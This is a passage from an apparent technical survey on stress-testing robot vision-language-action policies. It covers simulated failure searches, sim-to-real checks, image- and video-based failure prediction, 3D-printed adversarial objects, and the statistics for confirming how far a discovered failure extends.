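| π0.5 | Random | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| π0.5 | CMA-ES | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| π0.5 | Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Training on Q-DEG's scenes improved every policy on every set of altered scenes. The strongest evidence for using these scenes comes from OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 75.8% on the CMA-ES scenes after training on Q-DEG's scenes and 48.3% after training on other CMA-ES scenes.

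For π0.5, the evidence that variety helps is mixed. Training on CMA-ES scenes raised its success on Q-DEG's scenes by 32 points, while training on Q-DEG's scenes raised its success on CMA-ES scenes by only 3 points. The two versions averaged 79.1% and 80.9% over all four tests. π0-FAST barely improved on Q-DEG's own scenes, and its success on the normal tasks fell by 7 points.

Chance failures during selection also affect these numbers. Every altered scene had caused at least one failure in four attempts, so its success rate in those attempts was at most 75%. On retesting, the unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 77.4% of attempts on the random scenes.

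Zhao and colleagues also tested the retrained versions of π0.5 on a real Kinova arm with two tasks: reaching a bowl in the middle of the table and reaching one next to a plate. They had trained the starting policy on 40 simulated demonstrations per task and used 832 simulated episodes for each search. They then ran each version 20 times per task on the real arm, counting an attempt as successful if the gripper ended up around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes.

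The starting policy often moved to the same empty spot beside the bowl, and the versions trained on the other searches' scenes also tended to end up in fixed wrong places. The version trained on Q-DEG's scenes reached the bowl more consistently, which suggests that the training carried over from simulation to the real arm. It doesn't show that the failures Q-DEG found would occur on the real arm, because the researchers didn't recreate those scenes there.

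### Three ways to feed a search

Interpretability can help a search stay diverse, choose which scenes to run, or test a named cause. Among the methods described here, only the first use has been demonstrated on VLAs, and Q-DEG does it without naming any features. Features from MIND or from event-based ranking could give the map readable axes, such as how strongly "gripper near bowl" is active. An empty region of the map would then suggest a specific kind of scene to try.

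The software could choose which scenes to run by applying a failure probe to the policy's first activation in each candidate scene. FATE-VLA and RoboMD have shown that ranking candidates is useful, but they predict failure from scene settings and a separate set of embeddings. Using the policy's own activations is still a proposal, though SAFE's predictions after a single time step give some reason to think it could work. Computing one step in each of 1,000 candidate scenes takes about as many steps as two full episodes on the Long suite, so even a modest improvement in the choice of scenes could save more steps than the ranking takes.

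Such a probe could lose accuracy quickly as the search reaches unfamiliar scenes, as Mahato and Ren's probe did when they changed the kind of image damage. Retraining after each batch would help, as it does for FATE-VLA's surrogate. The search should also run some scenes that the probe predicts will be safe, because otherwise it would never find failures that the probe misses. A fair comparison between the probe and a surrogate based on scene settings would use the same candidates and the same number of episodes for both.

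Software could use a named cause of failure to generate pairs of scenes that differ only in that cause, but this use is also only a proposal. Revelio searches through named conditions, but Chaudhary and colleagues take the names from a list and test models that answer questions about images. For robots, Rogers and colleagues' description of feature 480 comes close to a named cause, but it describes a stalled grasp, which a scene generator can't control.

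### Pairs of scenes for the missed bowl

Suppose interventions on the policy suggest it misjudges the bowl's location when the camera is 20 degrees to the left of its normal position. A feature is active in most of the misses, and a language model describes it as "near rim of the bowl hidden". The whole bowl is visible from the normal position, but a milk carton hides its near rim from the left. Either the hidden rim or the new viewpoint could be causing the misses.

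With the camera on the left, the generator makes one scene in which the carton hides the rim and another in which the carton is just as far from the bowl but hides nothing. The bowl, lighting, starting pose and random noise stay the same. The generator then makes similar pairs for the normal camera, placing the carton where it hides the rim from that camera. The two explanations predict different results across these scenes.

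| Camera | Near rim | If the hidden rim is the cause | If the viewpoint is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Hidden | Misses | Misses |
| Left | Visible | Grasps the bowl | Misses |
| Normal | Hidden | Misses | Grasps the bowl |
| Normal | Visible | Grasps the bowl | Grasps the bowl |

The most valuable scene combines the normal camera position with a hidden rim, because the explanation predicts a failure there even though the policy usually succeeds with that camera position. A search based only on the finding that the left camera is risky would not prioritize this scene.

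Moving the carton also changes the obstacles around the arm, so the generator should use several positions that hide the rim and several that don't. A scripted controller should be able to grasp the bowl in all of them. The software can count the rim's visible pixels to confirm that each pair differs as intended.

If the tester runs 20 pairs for each camera position, the experiment takes 80 episodes, or 2.5% of Q-DEG's budget, not counting the episodes needed to find the explanation. Suppose that, with the camera on the left, the policy misses only in the hidden-rim scene in 13 pairs, misses only in the visible-rim scene in 2, and has the same outcome in both scenes in the other 5. If hiding the rim made no difference, a split of at least 13 to 2 in that direction would happen about once in 270 tries.

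Recording the feature's activation during these episodes tests whether its description is right. If the policy misses when the rim is hidden but the feature is inactive, the description is wrong, even though it led the tester to a real cause of failure. If the feature is equally active in both scenes of a pair, it may be responding to the carton rather than to the hidden rim.

If hiding the rim causes misses with both camera positions, the generator can add the fraction of the rim that is hidden to its search settings. It can then search for the smallest hidden fraction that causes a miss, and repeat this with mugs and pots. If the pairs show no difference, the tester can drop this explanation and return to the wider search.

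## Checking predicted failures on real robots

Suppose the carton experiment shows that the policy misses the bowl when something hides its near rim. All 80 episodes took place in a simulator, so the same policy might grasp a real bowl without trouble, or miss it for reasons the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in them. If J is the policy's success rate, then

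performance gap = |J(simulated) − J(real)|.

A policy can have the same success rate in simulation and on the real robot but fail in entirely different scenes. For example, if it fails in scenes 1 to 3 of ten in simulation and in scenes 4 to 6 on the robot, it succeeds 70% of the time in both, but none of the simulated failures occurs on the robot.

### Why simulated and real failures differ

Simulated images are cleaner than real ones because many fast simulators assume an ideal pinhole camera, which leaves out lens flare and distortion from camera motion. Changing the simulator can affect a model's performance as much as changing the scene. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports that the same GR00T N1.6 weights performed almost perfectly in one simulator and failed completely in another.

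A small error in camera alignment or timing can make the robot miss the bowl. If a camera one metre from the bowl is rotated one degree from its direction in training, the bowl appears about 1.7 cm from where it should. If the hand moves at 20 cm per second and a command arrives a tenth of a second late, the hand is 2 cm from where it should be. In both cases, the policy may have planned a good grasp. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the typical symptom of such mismatches as a correct plan that the robot carries out at the wrong place or time.

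Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. To run quickly, simulators reduce touching surfaces to a few points or springs and use simple rules for friction, so a simulated grasp can slip when a real one would hold. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes many episodes in which a policy placed the object correctly and the simulator then flung it away. Their software, SimuGuard, flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. After they lowered a threshold in the simulator, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, so the simulator had caused most of its apparent failures.

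Automatic success labels add their own errors. LIBERO checks the exact positions of objects, which aren't directly available on a real robot. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied a substitute, a success flag based only on the robot's own joint and gripper readings, in two simulated tasks. The flag sometimes marked failed attempts as successes. In the cube handover task, a detector could catch nearly all of these errors from the same kind of readings, but in the peg insertion task it also needed camera images.

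Simulation seems more likely to miss real failures than to produce false ones, at least in ordinary scenes. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran the same episodes in simulation and on a real arm, and the outcomes matched 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 episodes the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 only on the robot. GR00T N1.7 put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easier to knock away.

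The balance may be worse for scenes found by a search, because a search keeps whatever makes the policy fail, including scenes in which the simulator itself goes wrong. Calibrating the simulator helps, but *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that small remaining differences in friction or sensor noise can still make a policy behave erratically. It therefore trains a separate version of each policy for the simulator. This is reasonable for comparing policies, but a red team would then be looking for failures in different weights from those on the robot.

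### Agreement on ranking, rates and cause

Suppose the policy misses the simulated bowl in 3 of 20 episodes with the rim visible and in 15 of 20 with the rim hidden, and misses the real bowl in 8 and 18 of 20. The hidden-rim condition is worse both in simulation and on hardware, so the simulation is good enough to decide which condition needs more training data. But with the rim visible, the real failure rate is 40% instead of the simulated 15%, so the simulation can't be used to decide whether the robot is reliable in that condition.

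If the real counts are also 3 and 15, the rates match, but the causes may still differ. In simulation, the gripper might close short of the bowl because the policy misjudged the bowl's location. On the real table, the gripper might reach the bowl and then lose its grip because the carton pushed the arm sideways. More demonstrations with hidden rims could fix the simulated failure without fixing the real one.

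Broad labels can make causes look more similar than they are. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found the same types of failure in its simulator as on real robots, mostly during grasping and placing. This is useful evidence that the simulator's failures aren't meaningless, but both versions of the missed bowl would count as grasping failures even if their causes differed.

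Interpretability studies have rarely tested whether a specific failure found in simulation also happens on a real robot. Q-DEG's trials on a real arm didn't recreate the scenes it had found, and MIND's notes were wrong about most of the real failures that Ahmed and colleagues could check. The best evidence on whether predicted failures recur on real robots comes from studies that don't try to explain the failures.

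### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method that edits real camera images instead of using simulation. It predicts how much a change such as blue lighting will lower a policy's success rate, without running the robot under that change.

RoboART starts with images from the first moment of ordinary episodes. The image generator Imagen 3 edits each one according to a written request, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the table without covering any objects. Imagen 3 makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the one that best matches the request or rejects them all. The experiments used 100 edited images for each change.

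The policy then processes each edited image o, and the software takes an internal vector φ(o) that summarises what the policy received. It compares this vector with those for normal training images:

s(o) = average of 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ)) over the k most similar normal images oᵢ.

The score s is close to zero when the policy represents the edited scene much like scenes it knows. Scores above a threshold count as anomalies. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of anomalies among normal images matches the policy's normal failure rate, and then predict

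success rate under the change = 1 − share of edited images that are anomalies.

For example, if a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, its threshold is the value that about 35% of normal images exceed. If 88 of 100 edited images exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate is 12%.

The method needs the share of anomalies under each change to be close to the share of failures, but the images above the threshold don't have to be the ones where the policy will fail. Assuming the two shares are close is risky, because the policy might still handle an anomalous scene well.

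Majumdar and colleagues tested this on two diffusion policies, which produce movements by removing noise but are much narrower than a VLA. Both policies grasp objects with a Kuka arm and learned from the same set of more than 3,000 demonstrations. One is a standard diffusion policy, and the other is a hybrid that also uses a motion planner to reach the object. The researchers ran more than 500 real trials, with at least 20 for each policy under each of 12 changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height.

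| Images used for the prediction | Measure | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edited images per change | Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 edited images per change | Average error in success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| About 20 real images per change | Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| About 20 real images per change | Average error in success rate | 0.20 | 0.21 |

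RoboART therefore ranked the changes well. Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference.

The predicted rates are less convincing for the standard policy. Even with perfect predictions, the noise of 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. The hybrid's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this test can show, while the standard policy's 0.19 is about twice that. Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within that noise.

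Using real images of the changed scenes did not reduce the error, though the comparison is noisy because there were fewer real images than edited ones. Poor editing is therefore probably not the main problem. The less reliable step seems to be predicting a failed grasp from an unusual image.

When Imagen 3 changed the lighting, it left the shadows the same. An object it added could have a different shape in the overhead and wrist views. RoboART can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the first image, such as the lightweight bin that GR00T N1.7 knocked away.

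Majumdar and colleagues next collected about 100 new demonstrations, or an hour of recording, under each of the three changes predicted to hurt the hybrid policy most: blue light, a blue table and the new table height. After further training on these demonstrations, the policy's success rate under those changes was two to seven times as high as before. It was two to five times as high under the other light and table colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. This is a good result for about three hours of recording. However, they didn't train another copy of the policy on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen changes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using the predictions to choose the changes.

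RoboART resembles the proposal to rank candidate scenes by the policy's first activation. It shows that a signal from inside a policy can predict which changes will hurt performance on a real robot. Nobody has yet shown this for a VLA. RoboART's score is also a single distance, so it doesn't explain why the policy fails.

### Running a policy inside generated video

An edited photograph shows only the start of an episode. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a video generator to simulate what happens next. The team retrained Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate the images that should follow from the current images and a sequence of planned arm positions. The policy plans its next movements from the generated images, Veo generates the result, and this repeats for eight seconds. Veo generates all four camera views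 together to keep them consistent.

The policies were eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA that controls two arms. The team compared the generated episodes with more than 1,600 real trials. The ordinary tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks, and some instructions had typos or were in Spanish. People judged whether each generated episode succeeded.

The success rates predicted from the generated episodes ranked the eight policies accurately but were too low. The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any policy that the predictions wrongly rank above or below it, then averages these differences across all policies. For example, if three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time and the predictions are 40%, 45% and 10%,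 the top two are in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. MMRV uses only the order of the predictions, so predicting 20 points too low for every policy wouldn't change it.

The team also edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and built matching real scenes. For the policy that did best in the ordinary tests, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would reduce its success rate the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The MMRV was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The correlation is weak evidence by itself because there were only four kinds of change, and four random pairs of numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time.

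The videos also suggested that the policy failed with unfamiliar objects because it directed the arm to more familiar ones. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm went for a banana. The team reports that errors like this made up a significant portion of the generated failures with new objects, but does not report how often the real robot made the same error. The hardware tests therefore support the ranking of the changes much more than this explanation of the failures.

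For safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those where a tester would need both the image and the instruction to recognise the danger. In one generated episode, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block, and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

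These examples show that video can expose dangerous behaviour before anyone puts a real hand at risk. They don't establish how reliable the warnings are, because the team doesn't report how many predicted violations they tried to reproduce or how many failed to recur. They also don't report whether the robot did anything unsafe in scenes where Veo had predicted no problem, which would be the most important kind of error.

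### Where generated physics misleads

Veo is least reliable at simulating the robot's contact with objects, especially small ones. In one episode, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that generated objects could fall apart or change shape after contact, and that GPT-4o sometimes scored an episode as a success when the scene had hardly changed.

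The errors don't always go in the same direction. Veo underestimated success, but both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), some video models showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Overestimating success is worse for a red team because it hides the failures the team is looking for.

Training on recordings of failures helps a model predict real success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) tested its model on 12 combinations of policy and task, and adding these recordings raised the correlation between predicted and real success rates only from 0.93 to 0.95. More importantly, it reduced overestimates for policies that usually fail. According to the fitted lines, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get a predicted rate of about 26% without the failure data and 19% with it.

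Other papers from 2026 also report high correlations, but their tests differ. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 across varied policies, with 20 real trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies, but its model received each episode's action sequence in advance. The policy therefore never acted on a generated image, so the test left out one of the main ways that small errors grow.

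Speeding up video generation can also change how policies rank. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two policies in the wrong order when they generated video with only two sampling steps. A red team that speeds up its video model should check the ranking again.

Even when success rates correlate highly, the failures may differ. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven video models. For each failed episode, annotators recorded the stage at which the task failed and whether the cause was a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. The table compares five policies in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator that served as the reference, with the same policies in DW05, the video model that best predicted their success rates.

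| What the researchers compared across policies | Correlation, DW05 with simulator | Correlation, simulator with a second run of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Frequency of each type of failure | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Frequency of failure at each stage | 0.05 | 0.90 |

DW05 was moderately good at predicting which policies would fail more often but nearly useless at predicting where in the task they would fail. Chance doesn't explain this, since the failure stages were almost as repeatable as the success rates in the second run. In one task, a policy called FastWAM failed 66% of the time while grasping the smallest block. Another video model, DreamDojo, predicted 6%, with most failures happening while the robot placed a block.

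The video models also underestimated sharp drops in success. The researchers found pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded much less often in one than in the other, then ran the policy in both scenes in each video model. In 95% of the comparisons, the video model showed too small a change. When a bottle turned from −60 to −80 degrees, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to zero. Two of the seven video models predicted a drop, but of only 20 points, and four predicted an improvement. A red team relying on such a model could easily miss this kind of failure.

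The reference for these limits was a simulator, so nobody yet knows how well the models reproduce them on hardware. The researchers did test types and stages of failure in two tasks on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. For failure stages, correlations across four versions of the policy ranged from −0.25 to 0.48, depending on the model and the task. Four versions are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show no sign that the problem goes away with real recordings.

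### Printing the objects that cause failure

The most direct check is to build the scene predicted to cause the failure and run the robot in it. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with object shapes in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. Their software bends a 3D model of an object until a policy can no longer handle it, and they then 3D-print the result.

A 3D model is a mesh of small triangles. The software moves a few of the triangles' corner points, called handles, and keeps others fixed as anchors. It then calculates where the remaining points should go so that the surface bends smoothly instead of tearing or folding. Either GPT-4o, using pictures of the object, or a person can choose the handles.

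The search starts with many random displacements of the handles, runs the policy on each resulting shape in simulation, and keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates. For the next round, it copies these shapes and changes a random subset of their handles, which preserves most of each shape that already causes failures. Across 22 household objects, the search reduced grasping success by an average of 76% relative to its original value. A version that limited how far the handles could move reduced it by 58%.

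None of the policies is a VLA. Contact-GraspNet proposes grasps from 3D points, and the policy for the main hardware test inserts a USB plug using measured positions instead of camera images. The table shows how two altered plugs and two altered household objects compared with the originals.

| Object | Simulated success (%) | Real success (%) | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plug | 96 | 90 | – |
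| Altered plug 1 | 25 | 22.5 | 40 |
| Altered plug 2 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| Original mustard bottle | – | 80 | – |
| Altered mustard bottle | – | 30 | 20 |
| Original screwdriver | – | 90 | – |
| Altered screwdriver | – | 35 | 20 |

For the plugs, the ranking is the same in simulation and on hardware, and the rates are close enough that the differences could be due to chance. Retraining in simulation on each altered plug raised the success rate on real hardware from 22.5% to 90% for the first and from 55% to 82.5% for the second. This is the strongest evidence here that searching in simulation can find real failures and help repair them.

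It is probably a favourable case. The policy receives positions rather than images, so unrealistic rendering can't make it fail, and its training method was designed for transfer from simulation to real assembly. Goel and colleagues also printed only a few of the shapes they found, and they caution that other tasks may not transfer as well. They also say the method doesn't explain why a shape causes failure. A bent plug might rotate in the gripper or catch on the edge of the socket, and a person still has to work out which.

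### Choosing which failures to test on hardware

A search can return hundreds of failing scenes, while a lab may have time for only a few dozen real trials a day. The lab should first rerun the scenes in simulation, because many findings won't replicate. Zhang, Tang and colleagues selected pairs of scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten episodes each. Two scenes with the same true success rate of 50% would differ that much by chance about a quarter of the time, so the researchers fixed their list of pairs, ran ten new episodes of each scene, and kept even the pairs whose difference shrank. A red team can do the same, then use the new results to decide which findings to drop.

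The tester should next check whether the simulator caused the failure. If the failure disappears with finer contact settings or a different renderer, the simulator probably needs repair more than the policy does. Running a scripted controller is also a useful check. In the benchmarks that Zhou, Wu and colleagues audited, the scripted demonstrations had the same false contacts as the policies.

When a predicted failure depends on what the camera sees, a photograph can make many trials unnecessary. The tester hides the bowl's rim on the real table, takes a picture through the robot's cameras, and runs the policy on it without moving the arm. If the feature for a hidden rim is active in simulation but not on the real picture, the explanation may not hold on the real robot. The tester should also take a picture with the rim visible, because the feature might respond to anything unfamiliar in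 a real image. This check is a proposal, though Majumdar and colleagues' predictions from real images suggest that images from the start of a trial carry useful information.

The remaining findings need a priority. A simple score is

priority = share of tasks affected × harm per failure × chance that the trials change the decision.

The last factor matters because a trial is wasted if its result would not change what the team does. The numbers in this example are invented, and the harm of a missed grasp is set to 1.

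| Finding in simulation | Share of tasks | Harm | Chance of changing the decision | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a knife lying next to the block | 0.01 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Gripper misses when a carton hides the rim | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gripper misses on a green tablecloth | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gripper misses with the camera 75 degrees off | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

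The knife comes first even though it is rare, and the tester should use a blunt replica. The camera comes last because the operator can bolt it in place. If two findings seem to have the same cause, testing one of them is enough for the first round. If a finding takes much longer to set up, the tester should divide its score by the hours it needs.

Some trials, perhaps a quarter, should go to scenes in which simulation predicts success. Otherwise the red team will miss failures that simulation doesn't predict, which were the most common kind on *SO-101 Bench*. These scenes should vary things the simulator handles badly, such as the weight of the bowl, glare on its surface and command delays.

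Each real trial needs a matched control, such as one with the same carton placed where it doesn't hide the rim. Alternating the two conditions prevents a camera coming loose or a motor warming up from affecting only one of them. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, and someone who doesn't know the prediction should judge the outcomes from video.

If the real policy also misses more often when the rim is hidden, the ranking holds, and the counts give a first estimate of the miss rate. To test the cause, the tester can repeat the hidden-rim trials with the feature held at the level it has when the rim is visible, using an unrelated feature as the control, as in simulation. Grant and colleagues have already edited activations while a real arm was running. If the gripper reaches the bowl only when the tester changes the suspected feature, the explanation from simulation also holds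 on the real robot.

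## Measuring how far a discovered failure extends

Suppose the real robot also misses the bowl when a carton hides its near rim. It may fail only with this carton in this spot, or it may fail with any object whose near edge it can't see. An operator could avoid the narrow problem by moving the carton, but the broad one calls for retraining. Four tests show how far the failure extends.

| Question | Test | What a positive result supports |
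|---|---|---|
| Does it recur in the same scene? | Recreate the scene and run 20 new episodes | The failure wasn't bad luck |
| Does it occur in nearby scenes? | Make small random changes of known size | It doesn't depend on one exact arrangement |
| Does it occur wherever the stated condition holds? | Run new scenes with the condition, each matched with one without it | The condition makes failure more likely |
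| Does it occur in other tasks, robots or policies? | Repeat the matched test there | The weakness isn't specific to one system |

### Retesting the same scene

A search that tries many scenes will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose a policy fails 20% of the time in every scene, so no scene is worse than any other, and a search runs four episodes in each of 800 scenes. The chance of three or more failures in a given scene is

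4 · 0.2³ · 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.0272,

so about 22 scenes will show a failure rate of 75% or 100%. A language model asked what these scenes have in common would probably find something.

To remove such cases, the tester can run 20 fresh episodes in each candidate scene and keep the scenes with at least 10 failures. A scene flagged only by chance passes about 0.3% of the time, and a scene with a true failure rate of 60% passes about 87% of the time. The original four episodes can't count toward the 20, because the search chose the scene for its bad results in those episodes.

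Retesting 22 scenes takes 440 episodes, but it can't recover scenes that the search missed. A scene with a true failure rate of 60% produces three or more failures in four episodes only 48% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two failures would raise that to 82%, but it would also flag about 145 ordinary scenes, and retesting those would take about 2,900 episodes. That many episodes may be practical in simulation but not on a real arm.

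Small effects can fail to replicate even in larger experiments. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran six policies in 400 fixed simulated scenes, applying six changes one at a time and then all together. At medium strength, π0.5's success rate with all six changes together was 7 points lower than the share of scenes in which it had succeeded under every change separately. The gap seemed real because its 95% interval, 0.5 to 13.5 points, excluded zero. But when they repeated the test on the same scenes with a new random seed, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A 5.5-point gap in the other direction for SmolVLA also failed to replicate, but the larger gaps replicated.

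On a real robot, the tester can't recreate a scene exactly. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy from a fixed set of starting arrangements. From four of these, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before someone reorganised the lab and 0 of 8 afterwards. A tester who had run only the suspected failure scene that day would have blamed the scene. Each session should therefore include some episodes in an ordinary scene, to show whether something else has changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend overlaying a saved camera image on the live view to put objects back in place.

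### Mapping the nearby scenes

To find out how far the failure spreads around the original scene, the tester needs a measure of distance that combines centimetres with degrees. Sawada and Kasahara divide each change Δ by a typical size σ for that setting:

r = √((Δ₁/σ₁)² + (Δ₂/σ₂)² + …).

One unit of r is 3.48 degrees of swinging the camera around the table, or 6.4 cm of moving it closer or farther away. Swinging the camera 6.96 degrees and moving it 9.6 cm gives r = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

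They measured r from the normal scene, but a tester can also measure it from the failing one. At each of several distances, the tester changes the scene in 20 random directions and runs one episode in each. Suppose the policy fails 12 times at r = 1, 11 times at r = 2 and 4 times at r = 4, and its usual failure rate is 20%. The failure then seems to fade somewhere between r = 2 and r = 4. Running 20 different scenes once each is better than running one scene 20 times, because the aim is to learn about the area rather than a single point.

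The range of conditions that trigger a failure affects how much it matters. If a policy fails only when each of five independent settings is within a particular tenth of its range, about one in 100,000 random scenes will meet those conditions. Such a failure could happen every time the original scene is repeated and still almost never happen in use.

Mapping an area this way on a real arm takes many trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a small prediction model to choose which camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions to test in at most 100 trials. It aims to estimate how well one policy performs across such settings, but a tester could use a similar method to find where a failure stops.

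### Testing the stated condition

A description such as "the near rim is hidden" also covers scenes that look nothing like the one where the failure was found. Testing it requires new scenes that meet the condition in different ways, each paired with a matched scene that does not meet it.

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on a real robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. They expected a second red object to cause failures and objects of other colours to have little effect. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts with another red object in view and in 38 of 50 with only other colours. The difference is far too large to be chance, and they had stated the condition before running the trials.

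Suppose the policy fails in 12 of 20 scenes with the rim hidden and in 4 of 20 with it visible. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a random division of the 16 failures between the two groups would be at least this uneven. The two-sided p-value is about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain, since hiding the rim could add from about 10 to 60 percentage points to the failure rate. Vincent and colleagues point out that Fisher's test doesn't estimate how well the robot does in either condition, so the tester should also report both failure rates.

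Fisher's test also ignores the matching. If the tester built the scenes in pairs, the informative pairs are those in which only one of the two episodes failed. If the four visible-rim failures all came from pairs in which the hidden-rim episode also failed, there are eight informative pairs, all with the failure in the hidden-rim episode, and a sign test gives p = 0.008. If none of the failures overlapped, only the hidden-rim episode failed in 12 pairs and only the visible-rim episode failed in 4, which gives p = 0.08. The same totals can therefore be strong or weak evidence, so the tester should record the result of every pair.

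With twenty scenes per group, Fisher's test at the usual 0.05 threshold would miss a difference between true failure rates of 60% and 20% about a third of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes many more trials. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for separating policies that differ by less than 10 points. According to *PhAIL* (2026), most published real-robot tests of VLAs use 25 or fewer episodes per condition and give no confidence intervals.

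The tester must write down the condition before running the new scenes, because almost any set of finished episodes has some feature that seems to separate failures from successes, such as the carton's colour or the direction of the light. If a tester tries 20 descriptions that have nothing to do with failure, and each has a 2% chance of producing a gap as large as 12 to 4, at least one will produce such a gap about a third of the time. Adjusting a description afterwards causes the same problem. A tester who changes "hidden" to "mostly hidden" because the robot succeeded in two of the hidden-rim scenes discards the evidence against the explanation.

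If several descriptions need testing, the tester can divide the threshold for p by the number of descriptions, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for each of 20 descriptions. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) makes a similar correction when choosing the best of several policies. The tester also has to either fix the number of trials in advance or use a test designed for early stopping, because stopping a standard test as soon as the results look good produces too many false findings. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), an early-stopping test for comparing policies needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods.

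A condition's effect can also depend on what else changes. In Sawada and Kasahara's tests at medium strength, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each of six changes separately but failed under all six together in 13.5% of scenes. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all six together. These cases cancel out in the average, so a tester can't use the average to identify which scenes are safe.

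For policies that act partly at random, some of these reversals are probably noise. A policy that failed at random 3% of the time under each change and under the combination would still show a reversal in about 19% of scenes. Sawada and Kasahara found that the totals hardly changed when they repeated the tests, but random outcomes would also give stable totals. To rule out noise, they would need to show that the same scenes reversed again.

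### Evidence from image classifiers

The best evidence on how often such descriptions are right comes from image classifiers, where new test cases are very easy to produce. Several programs group similar images that a classifier gets wrong, so that a person can describe each group and learn where the classifier is weak.

These groups can make a failure look much more common than it is. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier's accuracy on such pictures look like zero. A search that stores only failed robot episodes has the same problem. If the policy misses the bowl in 10% of scenes where the rim is hidden, every such scene in the store will show a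 miss.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues checked such descriptions directly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images and wrote down where they thought the classifier did worse. The researchers then collected up to 40 images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object in general.

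| Source of the group | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 |
| Domino | 73 |
| All 136 descriptions tested | 51 |

Only Domino did significantly better than showing people random errors. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers took the matching images from the same collection the programs had searched, so they may have counted some of the original errors again.

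Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two programs. The three people who saw each group all gave the same description only 25% of the time. Robot red teams could be misled in the same way, because a neat description of a set of failures feels convincing even when it is wrong.

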